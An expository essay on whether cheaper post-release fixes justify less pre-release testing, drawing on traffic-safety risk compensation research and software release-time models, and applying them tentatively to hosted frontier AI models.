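# When cheaper post-release fixes justify less pre-release testing

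## Risk compensation, moral hazard and efficient adjustment

Engineers test brakes far more thoroughly than anyone proofreads a web page, partly because a brake fault is more expensive to fix after release and partly because it can do more harm before it is fixed. An editor who finds a typo in a published page can correct it in about a minute. A carmaker that finds a brake fault in a model already on the road has to trace the owners, get them to bring their cars in and pay a workshop for each repair, and none of that helps a driver who has already crashed.

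*Pre-release testing* is the search for faults before a product reaches its users, which can be measured in time, money or coverage. An *escaped fault* is one that testing misses. The developer may then make a *post-release fix*, such as a patch, a changed filter or a return to an older version, and the *repair cost* is what the developer spends on correcting one such fault. When the repair cost falls, the last hours of testing save less money, because the faults they would catch are now cheaper to fix after release. A developer that wants to keep its total cost low will therefore test less, by an amount derived in the next section.

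The repair cost leaves out the damage a fault does. Suppose a web page listing drug doses has a misplaced decimal point. Correcting it takes a minute, but by then a patient may have swallowed ten times the right dose. *External harm* is harm to people other than the developer that the developer doesn't have to pay for. It can fall on users, like the patient, or on *third parties*, who neither made the product nor chose to use it, like a pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes.

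A cut in testing is an *efficient adjustment* if it lowers total expected cost, counting costs to everyone affected, including patients and pedestrians. It is *moral hazard* if the developer tests too little because someone else bears part of the cost. Both appear as savings in the developer's own accounts.

### Peltzman and the car safety rules

Economists have long argued about a similar problem on the roads. *Risk compensation* means taking less care because a safeguard reduces the consequences of carelessness. Hedlund, in a lecture on injury prevention, described it as people "using up" extra safety through riskier actions. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, quotes a 1938 paper that predates the term. In it, Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, because a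 driver soon learns the new stopping distance and keeps the same relative margin as before.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous with a 1975 study. In the 1960s the US government had required carmakers to fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and several other devices. Peltzman estimated the rules' effect from American accident data for 1947 to 1972 and, according to Vrolix's summary, found that they had not changed the highway death rate. Deaths among people in cars fell somewhat, but deaths among pedestrians and others outside cars rose, and accidents that damaged only property became more common. If he was right, drivers had offset nearly all of the benefit.

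His explanation treats driving as a trade. Speed saves time, and some people enjoy it, but it also raises the chance of injury. In a slightly simplified form of the version that Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, set out, a driver picks the speed s that makes

V(s) − P(s) × L

as large as possible. Here V(s) is the money value of travelling at that speed, P(s) is the chance of an accident with injury, and L is what such an accident would cost the driver. The driver speeds up until one more mile per hour adds as much to the expected loss as it adds to V. An airbag lowers L, so each extra mile per hour carries a smaller expected penalty, and the best speed from the driver's point of view goes up. The pedestrian's injuries do not enter L at all, except so far as the law or the driver's conscience puts them there.

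This adjustment is rational. David Henderson, an economist who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented the result, describes the reverse trade on Econlib. On a family trip, his seven-year-old daughter wanted to unbuckle her seat belt to reach for a book. He let her, and slowed from between 65 and 70 miles per hour to 55 while she did it.

The model predicts the direction of the change in behavior but not its size, so a driver with an airbag may end up much safer, slightly safer, no safer, or conceivably worse off. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further. His theory of risk homeostasis holds that people drift back to a target level of risk, so only measures that change the target have a lasting effect. Peltzman's reasoning does not require a fixed target, and his near-total offset was an empirical finding that others could check.

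### How much drivers offset

Later studies mostly went against Peltzman. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting in the time series, but the engineering effect of the devices appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and reported little or no offsetting. Peltzman has since called his study "a primitive piece of work". In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he adds that his critics dispute the size of the response in particular cases but not the basic theory, which seems fair.

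A sharper test is to measure deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, who get no protection from a car's seat belts but are still at risk if belts make drivers careless, as they may. Cohen and Einav applied this test in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, covering the fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, when nearly all of them introduced belt laws. Drivers buckle up more when they expect danger, which can make belts look harmful in a naive comparison, so Cohen and Einav used the laws to isolate changes in belt use unrelated to road conditions. They found that each additional percentage point of use saved about 136 lives, with no statistically significant change in deaths among people outside cars.

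Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, replicated this work and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among occupants. Most of their estimates for people outside cars were indistinguishable from zero. But when they weighted states by population, three of four specifications showed more deaths among non-occupants after a state upgraded a weaker law to this kind, which could reflect a small Peltzman effect.

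Maheshri and Winston (2026), two of the economists who did the Washington State work, think the offset is larger than that. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, they point out that estimates from crash tests and police reports show belts reducing deaths by 40 to 60 percent, while studies of whole states find about 10 percent. They blame methods that ignore how drivers behave and which drivers choose to wear belts. But much of this gap exists because the figures measure different things. The large figures describe what a belt does for a person who wears one, while the studies of state laws describe what happens when a minority of people start wearing one. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 30 percent of people wore belts where no law existed, and a law with strong enforcement added about 22 points. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk by 45 percent, that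 change in use should lower occupant deaths by about 11 percent, against the 5 to 9 percent that Anderson and colleagues measured. Careless driving could account for some of the remaining shortfall. Some of it could also arise because cautious people, who crash less anyway, are the most likely to obey a new law.

The best-known contrary result comes from the 2006 study by Winston and his co-authors. They examined 1,307 drivers in Washington State between 1992 and 1996, of whom 271 moved to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on the chance of an accident or on its severity, and they inferred that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips. However, they had no data on speed, and their sample included only 32 accidents with possible or evident injury, against 614 that damaged property alone, which is a small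 number for detecting a fall in injuries. The lack of a significant effect is therefore fairly weak evidence that drivers' behaviour cancelled out a safety benefit.

Outside traffic, *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) measured risk compensation directly on the streets of Paris. In more than 4,500 encounters, testers asked pedestrians for directions from one metre away, some wearing a surgical mask and some not, and the pedestrians were then free to move. People stood between 1 and 4 centimetres closer to a masked tester. To see whether this could undo the mask's protection, the researchers assumed that a mask only halves the risk of infection and that people come 15 centimetres closer because of it. Even under these deliberately unfavourable assumptions, wearing a mask still lowered the risk in every case.

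People do respond to safeguards, and their response usually offsets part of the gain. We can't infer from this how large the offset is for software firms, which have budgets and schedules and may respond more strongly than pedestrians do. But it does mean that nobody can assume carelessness will cancel out the benefit of a cheaper fix.

### Whether seat belts show moral hazard at all

Textbooks often use the belted driver as an example of moral hazard, but Christopher Adolph of the University of Washington argues in *Misapplying moral hazard* that they should stop. He defines moral hazard as a shift of the possible bad consequences of one actor's choices to others in a way that encourages risk. Flood insurance fits this definition because households build valuable houses on land that floods when someone else guarantees the loss. A seat belt gives no such guarantee, since the driver can still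 be maimed or killed and money cannot make up for that. Adolph thinks a modest cut in the risk of death should hardly tempt anyone to drive measurably worse.

He is right that a belt does not, by itself, move a cost from one person to another. His argument is weaker on drivers' incentives, because the trade described above needs only a lower L, and L can fall a good deal without reaching zero. He also says little about the pedestrian, whose loss was already outside the driver's calculation. Hoy, Huang and colleagues (2023) build their model around this point in *New Safety Technologies and Vehicle Safety*, separating devices that reduce the driver's loss in a crash, such as airbags, from devices that make a crash less likely, such as better brakes. In their model, an airbag always leads to less careful driving and so puts more risk on others. Better brakes help other people too, unless the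 driver relaxes so much that crashes become more likely than before.

A cheap post-release fix is like an airbag in that it reduces the developer's loss from an escaped fault but does not keep the fault out of the product. Unlike an airbag, which does not protect pedestrians, a fast fix also shortens the harm to everyone else. Whether a safeguard leaves people worse off overall depends on the relative size of these effects, and the later discussion of who bears the harm covers when this happens.

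### Three questions about a cut in testing

Complaints that a developer "tests less now because it can just patch later" contain three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Whether testing has fallen can depend on how it is measured. A developer may spend fewer weeks on testing and still cover more cases if software now runs checks that people once ran by hand.

Pre-release testing can shrink for reasons other than cheaper fixes, such as a budget cut or a rival's launch that makes every week of delay more expensive. Traffic research shows how hard it is to identify the cause. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) matched Israeli police records for 2018 with a register of 2.6 million cars. Car models with systems that warn of lane drift, short following distance or nearby pedestrians drew roughly 11 to 14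 percent more speeding tickets. After adjusting for drivers' tendency to break rules, with parking tickets as a proxy, the link held only for violation-prone drivers. The warning systems may have encouraged those drivers to speed, or people who like to drive fast may buy well-equipped cars. A single year of records by car model is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

More speeding or less testing does not show whether total cost rose, counting harm to other people. Henderson told Peltzman at that first workshop that if a safer car lets people drive faster, the time they save is a benefit, which a count of deaths and injuries leaves out. Peltzman was asking whether the rules had met their goal, and did no cost-benefit analysis. Likewise, a developer that tests for two weeks less gives its users the product two weeks sooner, and that benefit should be counted along with any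 harm the escaped faults do to users and third parties.

Only a comparison of total costs can distinguish efficient adjustment from moral hazard. An editor who stops proofreading a hobby page because corrections are nearly free has probably harmed nobody. The publisher of the dosage table could make the same cut for the same reason and leave its readers much worse off. Even a rise in total cost does not quite prove moral hazard, because a developer that pays for every injury may simply misjudge how many faults will escape. A rise in total cost is also harder to establish than the cut in testing or the reason for it, because harm to outsiders seldom appears in the developer's records.

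### Why makers can change a frontier AI model after release

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its behaviour comes largely from its parameters, or weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. In most cases the developer sells access but keeps the model, which runs on the developer's servers and returns only its answers to users. The developer of such a *hosted model* can retrain it, put a filter in front of it, rewrite the standing instructions it receives with each request, or replace it with an earlier version. Users install nothing, and the change can apply from their next request. Repairing a hosted model is therefore much more like fixing the web page than the brakes, although finding out why a model misbehaves can take far longer than spotting a typo.

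Some developers instead publish the parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The developer of such an *open-weight model* can release a corrected version but cannot change the copies other people already have.

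## How a cheaper fix lowers the best amount of testing

In 1980 Okumoto and Goel published a model for finding the cheapest time to stop testing software, and much of the later work on release timing builds on it. A developer can use it to calculate how much less to test when post-release fixes become cheaper. The simplest case is a developer that bears every cost, including all the harm that escaped faults do to users and third parties. For this developer, the cheapest schedule is also the efficient one.

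### Weighing one more week of testing

Let a be the number of faults in the product when testing begins, and m(T) the number that testers have found after T weeks. Testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number still there, and b is the constant of proportion:

dm/dT = b(a − m), with m(0) = 0.

The solution is

m(T) = a(1 − e^(−bT)),

which leaves a·e^(−bT) faults to escape. With 100 faults and b = 0.1 per week, testers find between nine and ten faults in the first week but only about one in the 24th, because by then there are few left to find.

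Three prices complete the model. A fault costs c1 to fix if testers catch it before release, and c2 if it escapes. Here c2 includes both the repair cost and the harm the fault does before the fix arrives. Each week of testing costs c3. Okumoto and Goel meant this as the cost of the testing itself, but Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, note that the delay cost can go into it as well. With one party paying for everything, c3 also has to cover what users lose by waiting for the product. The total cost of testing for T weeks is then

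C(T) = c1·m(T) + c2·[a − m(T)] + c3·T,

or, after rearranging,

C(T) = c1·a + (c2 − c1)·a·e^(−bT) + c3·T.

Every fault costs at least c1, each fault that escapes testing adds c2 − c1, and each week of testing adds c3. In *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, Nagaraju and Fiondella assume the product has a finite life and count c2 only for faults that appear during it. This changes the total cost but not the best time to stop testing, unless the product would be obsolete before testing ended.

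One more week of testing costs c3. It also catches about ab·e^(−bT) more faults, each of which saves c2 − c1. The developer should continue as long as the saving is larger than the cost, and stop when

(c2 − c1)·ab·e^(−bT) = c3.

Solving for T gives the best testing time,

T* = (1/b)·ln[ab(c2 − c1)/c3],

where ln is the natural logarithm. The weekly saving keeps shrinking while c3 stays the same, so the cost curve has a single lowest point. If even the start of testing catches too little to pay for itself, which happens when ab(c2 − c1) is no larger than c3, the best testing time is zero.

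Preetha and Ramasamy (2016), in *Importance of Release Time Determination for Success in Software Development Projects*, give the same rule in a form a test manager could use: testing should stop when the number of faults found per week drops to c3/(c2 − c1).

The repair cost is part of c2, so T* falls when fixes become cheaper. Each time the gap c2 − c1 halves, the best schedule gets shorter by ln 2 divided by b, which is about seven weeks when b is 0.1. The number of faults that escape on the best schedule is c3/[b(c2 − c1)], which doubles each time the gap halves. This number doesn't depend on a, so a developer whose product starts with twice as many faults should test for about seven weeks longer at that value of b and release it with the same number left. Roy and Bagchi (2004), in *The Development, Testing, and Release of Software Systems in the Internet Age*, proved that the number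 of faults left when testing ends is also a constant in a more general model, where testing starts during development and continues after release.

### A repair cost that falls from 16 to 1

A hypothetical product has 100 faults and a find rate b of 0.1 per week, with costs in thousands of dollars. A fix before release costs 1, and a week of testing costs 5. A fix after release initially costs 16, and each escaped fault causes harm worth 5, so the total cost per escaped fault, c2, is 21. The developer then starts delivering fixes over the internet, which cuts the repair cost to 1 and c2 to 6.

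| | Weeks of testing | Escaped faults | Fixes before release | Fixes after release | Harm | Cost of time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair cost 16, best schedule | 36.9 | 2.5 | 97.5 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 184.4 | 334 |
| Repair cost 1, old schedule | 36.9 | 2.5 | 97.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 184.4 | 297 |
| Repair cost 1, best schedule | 23.0 | 10.0 | 90.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 115.1 | 265 |

Before the change, it was worth testing until the rate of discovery fell to one fault every four weeks. Now the developer should stop when it falls to one a week, which happens 14 weeks sooner. Four times as many faults escape, and the harm rises from 12.5 to 50. But the shorter schedule saves 69 in time, and spending on fixes stays the same because a fix now costs 1 whether it is made before or after release. The developer ends up about 32 better off than on the old schedule. The shorter schedule is efficient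 even though users meet more faults, because the total cost includes the extra harm and still falls.

The find rate in the example is realistic. *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency* (Huang and Lyu, 2005) describes a database application of about 1.3 million lines in which testers removed 328 faults in 19 weeks, and long further testing brought the total to 358. In a command and control system, testers removed 136 faults in 21 weeks and had removed 188 after three and a half years. If those totals were complete, the curve above gives find rates of about 0.13 and 0.06 per week. If some faults were never found, the true rates were lower. Huang and Lyu also cite the software engineer Barry Boehm's finding that a fix in use usually costs about ten times as much as one in testing, so the example's 21 is on the high side of normal and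 its 6 is somewhat below normal.

### What the result rests on

The curve m(T) assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, but real faults differ a great deal. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) instead assumes many faults that seldom cause a failure and a few that often do, which matches engineers' experience. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured the consequences for fuzzing, an automatic method that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. They tested almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, and found that each additional vulnerability took exponentially more machines to find within a fixed time. They simulated the extra machines by speeding up the clock on recorded runs. This leaves out the work of coordinating the machines, so the number really needed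 is probably higher.

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, have a similar long tail of rare failures. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) drew test cases from about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents and tracked the chance that the next session would contain a kind of failure testers had not yet seen. After thousands of draws, that chance had fallen only from about 0.15 to below 0.1.

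A long tail of hard-to-find faults makes the best schedule much more sensitive to the repair cost. Suppose testers find half of the 100 faults at a rate of 0.18 per week and the other half at 0.02, which keeps the average at 0.1. The best schedule is then 69 weeks when c2 is 21 and 19 weeks when c2 is 6, whereas the standard formula gives 37 and 23. The cheaper fix therefore justifies cutting about 50 weeks of testing instead of 14. Once testers have found the easy faults, they find the hard ones at a low and almost constant rate, so a modest change in the value of finding a fault changes the best stopping time by many weeks.

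The same thing happens with the logarithmic curve that Musa and Okumoto proposed, which fits the fuzzing results better. In it, m(T) = (1/θ)·ln(λθT + 1), where λ is the find rate at the start and θ sets how quickly it declines. The marginal condition then gives

T* = (c2 − c1)/(θ·c3) − 1/(λθ),

so the best testing time is roughly proportional to the gap between c2 and c1. A cut of three quarters in the gap, as in the example, removes slightly more than three quarters of the testing.

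The model also treats all faults as equally harmful. If harm varies but is unrelated to how hard a fault is to find, only its average matters and the answer stays the same. If serious faults are harder to find than trivial ones, the best amount of testing can rise or fall. Suppose 99 of the 100 faults do no harm and one does harm of 500, which keeps the average at 5, and the repair cost is 1. If testers find the serious fault at the usual rate of 0.1 per week, the best schedule is still 23 weeks, which leaves a one in ten chance that the fault escapes. At 0.03 per week, the best schedule is 37 weeks. At 0.01 per week, the first week of testing lowers the expected harm by just under 5, which is less than the week costs, and each later week lowers it by less. The cheapest schedule is then no testing, and the serious fault is sure to escape. A developer in this position needs a better test or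 some other protection, because more of the same testing would cost more than the harm it prevents.

Some release rules do separate faults by severity. *Determination of Optimal Software Release Time Based on Number of Errors* (Yoo, Lee and Park, 2011) models testing that continues until testers have found and corrected a set number of major errors. Such a rule still relies on testing to find the major errors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their stopping rule for AI agents ignores how costly a failure is. They add that no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited damage.

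The standard model assumes that every fix works at once and adds no new faults. Kumar, Panwar and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Decisions on Software Release and Post-Release Testing*, drop both assumptions and let fixes fail or add new faults. When hurried patches fail more often than fixes made during testing, c2 rises relative to c1 and the best schedule gets longer. Faults that nobody can repair have a larger effect, because cheaper repairs don't reduce their cost. If one escaped fault in ten were beyond repair and cost 156 instead of 6, the average c2 would return to 21 and the best schedule to 36.9 weeks.

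The assumption of a single payer matters most for moral hazard. Kumar and colleagues count liability, unhappy users, lost revenue and a damaged reputation among the costs of a fault after release, and these are the ways harm reaches the developer. The developer's own c2 leaves out any harm it doesn't bear, so it will choose a shorter schedule than the efficient one. In the example, harm makes up the whole gap between c2 and c1 after the price cut, so a developer that bore none of it would have no reason to test.

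### Estimating a and b while testing is still going on

A developer doesn't know a or b in advance and has to estimate them from the faults found so far. Nagaraju and Fiondella tried this on a published record of 397 faults, with illustrative prices of $100 for a fix in testing, $15,000 for a fix in use and $20 per unit of testing time. They refitted the model at regular intervals and noted when the current time first passed the estimated T*. This happened after 30,500 units, and releasing then would have cost 1.208 times the true minimum. Waiting until 51,000 units would have brought the cost within 0.3 percent of that minimum. They had to assume that the record contained every fault, and a single data set can't show that following the formula usually ends testing too early.

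A developer unsure of its find rate should test for somewhat longer than its best guess of T*, because stopping too early adds more to the total cost than stopping too late by the same amount. In the example with cheap fixes, stopping ten weeks too early adds 36, while testing ten weeks too long adds 18. Each extra week of testing costs the same, but each further week cut misses more faults than the one before.

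### Cheaper and better tests before release

Testing can also get cheaper. If a week of testing costs less, c3 falls and the best schedule gets longer, by about seven weeks for each halving of c3 in the example. But automation usually cuts only the wages and machine time in c3, not the cost of delay, so the effect may be small for a product whose users or investors are waiting.

Tests that find faults faster raise b, and their effect on the best schedule depends on how much testing the developer was already doing. If b doubles to 0.2 per week while c2 is 6, the best schedule drops from 23 weeks to 15, and the number of escaped faults drops from 10 to 5. If c2 is only 1.5, no testing was worth doing before the improvement, but about three and a half weeks are worthwhile after it. A small improvement in b lengthens the best schedule when bT* is below 1, because each week of testing now finds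 more faults, and shortens it when bT* is above 1, because the faults run out sooner. At bT* = 1, the best schedule finds about 63 percent of the faults.

A new tool may instead reach faults that the old tests would have missed. Huang and Lyu model this as an additional fraction of faults found during testing. According to Preetha and Ramasamy's summary, a larger fraction lengthens the best schedule and lowers the total cost, though a more expensive tool shortens the schedule. The tool is worth buying if it costs less than (c2 − c1) times the number of additional faults it catches. Cheaper post-release fixes reduce c2 − c1, which weakens the case for better tests as well as for longer testing.

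Cheap tests are often less accurate, which can also lengthen testing. Li and colleagues extended their method to use a cheap but fallible labeller, such as an AI model that judges whether a session contains a failure. They collected trusted labels, which the procedure treats as correct, for only a sample of sessions. Certifying that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 percent then took an average of 896 trusted labels and 8,943 sessions, instead of 3,045 of each. The procedure needed more sessions to allow for the cheap labeller's mistakes. Other methods skip some tests altogether. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a new AI model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, from its scores on a few of them. For the model DeepSeek-R1, the typical error was 23 percent with one known score and 5 percent with ten. A developer could run far fewer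 benchmarks this way and lose little information about average performance, but could miss faults that only the skipped tests would reveal.

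## What economic models of software release predict

In Okumoto and Goel's model, the developer stops testing on release day and chooses that day without considering the number of customers. Both assumptions fit software poorly, because testers can keep working after release and one patch can repair every copy. Economists who dropped these assumptions have often found that releasing early and fixing bugs later benefits users as well as vendors.

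The best case for releasing software earlier is that people who get a product ten weeks sooner can use it for ten more weeks. Some of the faults they meet appear only on particular machines, so no amount of testing before release would have caught them. If the vendor keeps testing after release, it can fix many of the others before most users run into them. A vendor without competitors also collects only part of what an earlier release is worth to its customers, so it may wait too long. If this is right, the problem is software released too late, not too early as people usually complain.

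### One patch for every copy

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a firm that chooses when to enter the market and how much to invest in fixing its product afterwards. A software patch costs about the same to write however many people use it, and almost nothing to copy. The vendor of a popular program can spread that cost over more copies, so it has more reason to release early with more bugs. In this model, market size has no effect on the quality of physical goods.

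Adding buyers to Okumoto and Goel's formula has a similar result. Suppose a patch costs F, each escaped fault costs each of N buyers h, and each week of delay costs each buyer v. Leaving out testers' wages and the cost of fixes before release, the best testing time is

T* = (1/b)·ln[ab(h/v + F/(vN))].

The cost of a patch affects the result only through F/(vN), which shrinks as the market grows. For a physical product, the total repair cost grows in proportion to N, so N cancels out. The table uses 100 faults, a find rate of 0.1 per week, and $5 for both h and v. A patch costs $16,000, and a physical repair costs $16 per copy.

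| Best weeks of testing | 1,000 buyers | 10,000 buyers | 100,000 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, one patch for all copies | 37.4 | 25.8 | 23.3 |
| Physical product, each copy repaired | 37.4 | 37.4 | 37.4 |

In the 2006 journal version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, the software monopolist releases a buggier product than a comparable maker of physical goods and invests more in repairs afterwards. But it releases later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society.

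The formula suggests how this can happen. Suppose the vendor can charge buyers for only half of what an earlier release is worth to them, and lower prices or sales make it bear only half of what faults cost them, but it still pays for the whole patch. Halving h and v leaves h/v unchanged but doubles F/(vN), so with 10,000 buyers the vendor tests for 28 weeks, although 25.8 would be best for everyone together. Arora and his co-authors reached their result with a richer model, in which total sales depend on the release date and the level of patching.

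The 2003 version also adds a competitor. The firm whose product customers value more always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but its customers can use it sooner and get better support, because the firm invests more in patching. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) tested part of this by comparing vendors that shared the same flaw. It found that the time a vendor takes to patch depends on rivals in its own market and on firms in other markets that share the flaw. This is evidence that competition affects patching, but it provides little evidence about whether competition also leads firms to release earlier.

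### Testing that continues after release

Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob (2012), in *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems*, modelled a vendor that builds software to order for large organisations and keeps testing it for a while after release. This vendor releases earlier and has a lower total expected cost than one that stops testing on release day. More bugs remain undetected at release, but users experience fewer failures over the product's life. The results held when the cost of entering the market late was uncertain.

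Roy and Bagchi's equations for a closely related model show why. After release, testers and users search at the same time, and the vendor pays the high cost of a fault in use only when a user finds it first. Roy and Bagchi expect users to find faults more slowly than testers do, so testers catch most of the faults found in this period.

In the previous section's example with cheap fixes, each fault that reaches users costs 5 (in thousands of dollars) more than one caught in testing. Suppose that the weekly cost of 5 consists of 2 for the testers and 3 for the delay, and that users find faults at half the testers' rate. A vendor that stops testing on release day should then release after 23 weeks with 10 faults left. A vendor that keeps testing should release after 15 weeks with 22 faults left, and stop testing in week 27. Users meet 6 of those faults before testing stops and, if they eventually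 meet every remaining fault, another 4 afterwards. They therefore meet 10 faults under either policy, but continued testing gets them the product eight weeks sooner and cuts the total cost from 265 to 248. Roy and Bagchi assume that each further week of delay costs more than the one before. Under that assumption, continued testing also reduces the number of faults that users meet, which agrees with what Jiang and colleagues found.

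This advantage depends on how faults cause harm. In Roy and Bagchi's model, a fault harms one user once, and the vendor removes it as soon as anyone discovers it. Overlapping the two searches is worth much less if a fault hits thousands of users in the same hour or keeps causing harm that nobody notices.

Jiang and colleagues found that a vendor should release earlier when its testing resources are due to shrink after release, although one would expect it to wait until its testers have finished. A vendor that moves its testers to another project after a launch has therefore not necessarily launched too soon.

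### Users as testers

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day by 2010. In 2002, Microsoft's chief executive told customers that automatic error reports had allowed the company to use the first major update to Windows XP to address 29 percent of the errors involving the system and the programs running on it. August and Niculescu (2013) cite both figures in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*. They add that testers often can't reproduce a user's failure by repeating the same input, because the cause lies in the user's other software or files.

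Their model follows a product from the day it could first go on sale until the vendor drops it. The vendor stops testing at release. After that, each user who agrees to send error reports slightly raises the rate at which faults are found, so discovery speeds up as the product spreads. The vendor earns the price of each copy and pays for testing, sorting reports and fixing faults. It also loses goodwill in proportion to the number of users times the number of faults remaining. The vendor therefore loses much less goodwill from a fault found in the first weeks, when few people have the product, than from one that remains until the product is widely used.

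More error reporting usually justifies an earlier release when lost goodwill is expensive compared with sorting reports. It justifies a later release when sorting is expensive, goodwill costs are low and users find faults slowly compared with the firm's own testers, because the vendor then does better to find more faults itself before release. In one numerical example, the best release date moved later as more users sent reports, but moved earlier once the potential market was twice as large. The shifts were very small, with all the best dates falling between 0.94 and 0.99 on a scale where the product's whole life lasted 1.5. The example is therefore better evidence that the direction can change than that the change matters much.

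A vendor that fixes faults too slowly also has reason to delay release, because an early release produces reports that it can't act on. In a preliminary numerical study, August and Niculescu found that the vendor also releases later as the share of severe bugs rises.

A vendor can also recruit users before launch through a beta test, in which a limited group tries the unfinished product. In the model, faults found this way lose the vendor almost no goodwill. A vendor that has few bugs and can handle reports cheaply should launch later as the beta group grows, because it gains from using the larger group for longer. The games company Blizzard did this when it both extended a beta test and enlarged the group. A vendor that finds reports expensive to handle should launch sooner instead.

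Some vendors pay outsiders to look for security flaws. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, modelled these "bug bounties" as a race between ethical hackers, who report a flaw for a reward, and malicious ones, who exploit it. A bounty makes it more likely that an ethical hacker finds a severe flaw first. This lowers the value of further testing, so the vendor releases earlier. Gal-Or and colleagues advise earlier release only for firms that can check reports and deploy fixes safely, and they regard bounties as an addition to strong internal testing. AI tools can help draft patches faster, but they also create more sorting and verification work, so their net effect is unclear.

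### When the vendor runs the software itself

Choudhary and Zhang (2015), in *Patching the Cloud*, compared a vendor that runs its software on its own servers with one whose customers run it themselves. They found that the hosting vendor releases earlier, with more defects, and patches a smaller proportion of them, even though it pays more of the cost of defects. It also makes a larger profit. After patching, hosted software still has more defects than software that customers run, but it may have fewer than would be best for society.

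The formula with buyers offers one possible explanation for the release date. Suppose hosting raises the vendor's share of the benefit of speed, and of the harm from faults, from a half to four fifths. With 10,000 buyers, the vendor's best schedule then falls from 28 weeks to 26.4, closer to the efficient 25.8.

If hosting raised only the vendor's share of the harm, the vendor would extend its testing to 31 weeks. So, in this formula at least, the host must also gain more from an early start. That is plausible because customers usually pay for hosted software by subscription. *Comparison of Software Quality Under Perpetual Licensing and Software as a Service* (Choudhary, 2007) examines how subscription affects spending on quality. The formula doesn't include the choice of which defects to fix, so it can't explain why the host in *Patching the Cloud* patches fewer of them.

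### What happens when the assumptions fail

A vendor that cares only about profit takes its users' losses into account when faults reduce its price, sales or goodwill. If buyers can't judge the product's faults before they pay and don't punish the vendor afterwards, the vendor bears none of the harm. In the example with 10,000 buyers, a monopolist in that position that collects half the benefit of speed will test for 19 weeks instead of 25.8, so it releases too soon rather than too late.

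Cheap repairs make this change from too much testing to too little more likely. With a patch cost of $16,000, a vendor that collects half the benefit of speed still tests too long if it bears at least 34 percent of the harm. With a patch cost of $1,000, that threshold rises to 49 percent. An expensive patch discourages early release even when the vendor ignores part of its users' losses. When the patch is cheap, the vendor will test too little in almost every case where its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefit.

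Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2005), in *Internet Security, Vulnerability Disclosure, and Software Provision*, found that a vendor spends too little on security, the opposite of the monopolist result in *Sell First, Fix Later*. Their vendor chooses its security spending before the sale, its price and whether to announce flaws. It does not choose a release date, so it cannot offset its neglect of quality by delaying release too long. A likely reason for the neglect is that the vendor must set a price that suits the least keen buyer, who in this model also loses least in an attack, so its revenue does not reflect the full value of better security to other buyers.

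Customers who run software on their own machines have to install each patch, and some don't, which leaves them exposed to attackers who can work out the flaw from the patch. A hosting vendor avoids this problem by applying the fix on its own servers. *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* finds that patching can raise total welfare when patches are cheap for customers to install or for the vendor to develop, which suggests that this advantage matters a good deal.

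Harm to third parties weakens the case for early release more directly, because people who never bought the product can't respond to its faults by paying less for it.

The models also assume that repairs work. August and Niculescu assume that fixes add no new bugs, though they expect their results to hold if most fixes are sound. August, Dao and Kim point out that automatic updates sometimes crash the computers they are meant to protect, and a vendor that updates everybody at once spreads a bad fix as quickly as a good one. Faults that nobody can repair weaken the argument for less pre-release testing even more, because testing after release helps users only if the vendor can act on what it finds. A vendor should therefore look for these faults before release.

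### What the models imply for a hosted AI model

None of the models described so far covers the release of an AI system, so their predictions for a hosted AI model are inferences.

A single change to a hosted model reaches all its users, so the reasoning in *Sell First, Fix Later* would predict an early release followed by heavy spending on repairs. But it also implies that cheaper repairs should hardly change the release date of a very popular model. With 100,000 buyers, even a free patch would shorten the best schedule in the table only from 23.3 weeks to 23. At that scale, the schedule depends on how much a fault harms each user compared with the value of having the product a week sooner. Faster fixes can still justify less testing because they reduce that harm, but the developer's savings on repairs are a poor reason to test less.

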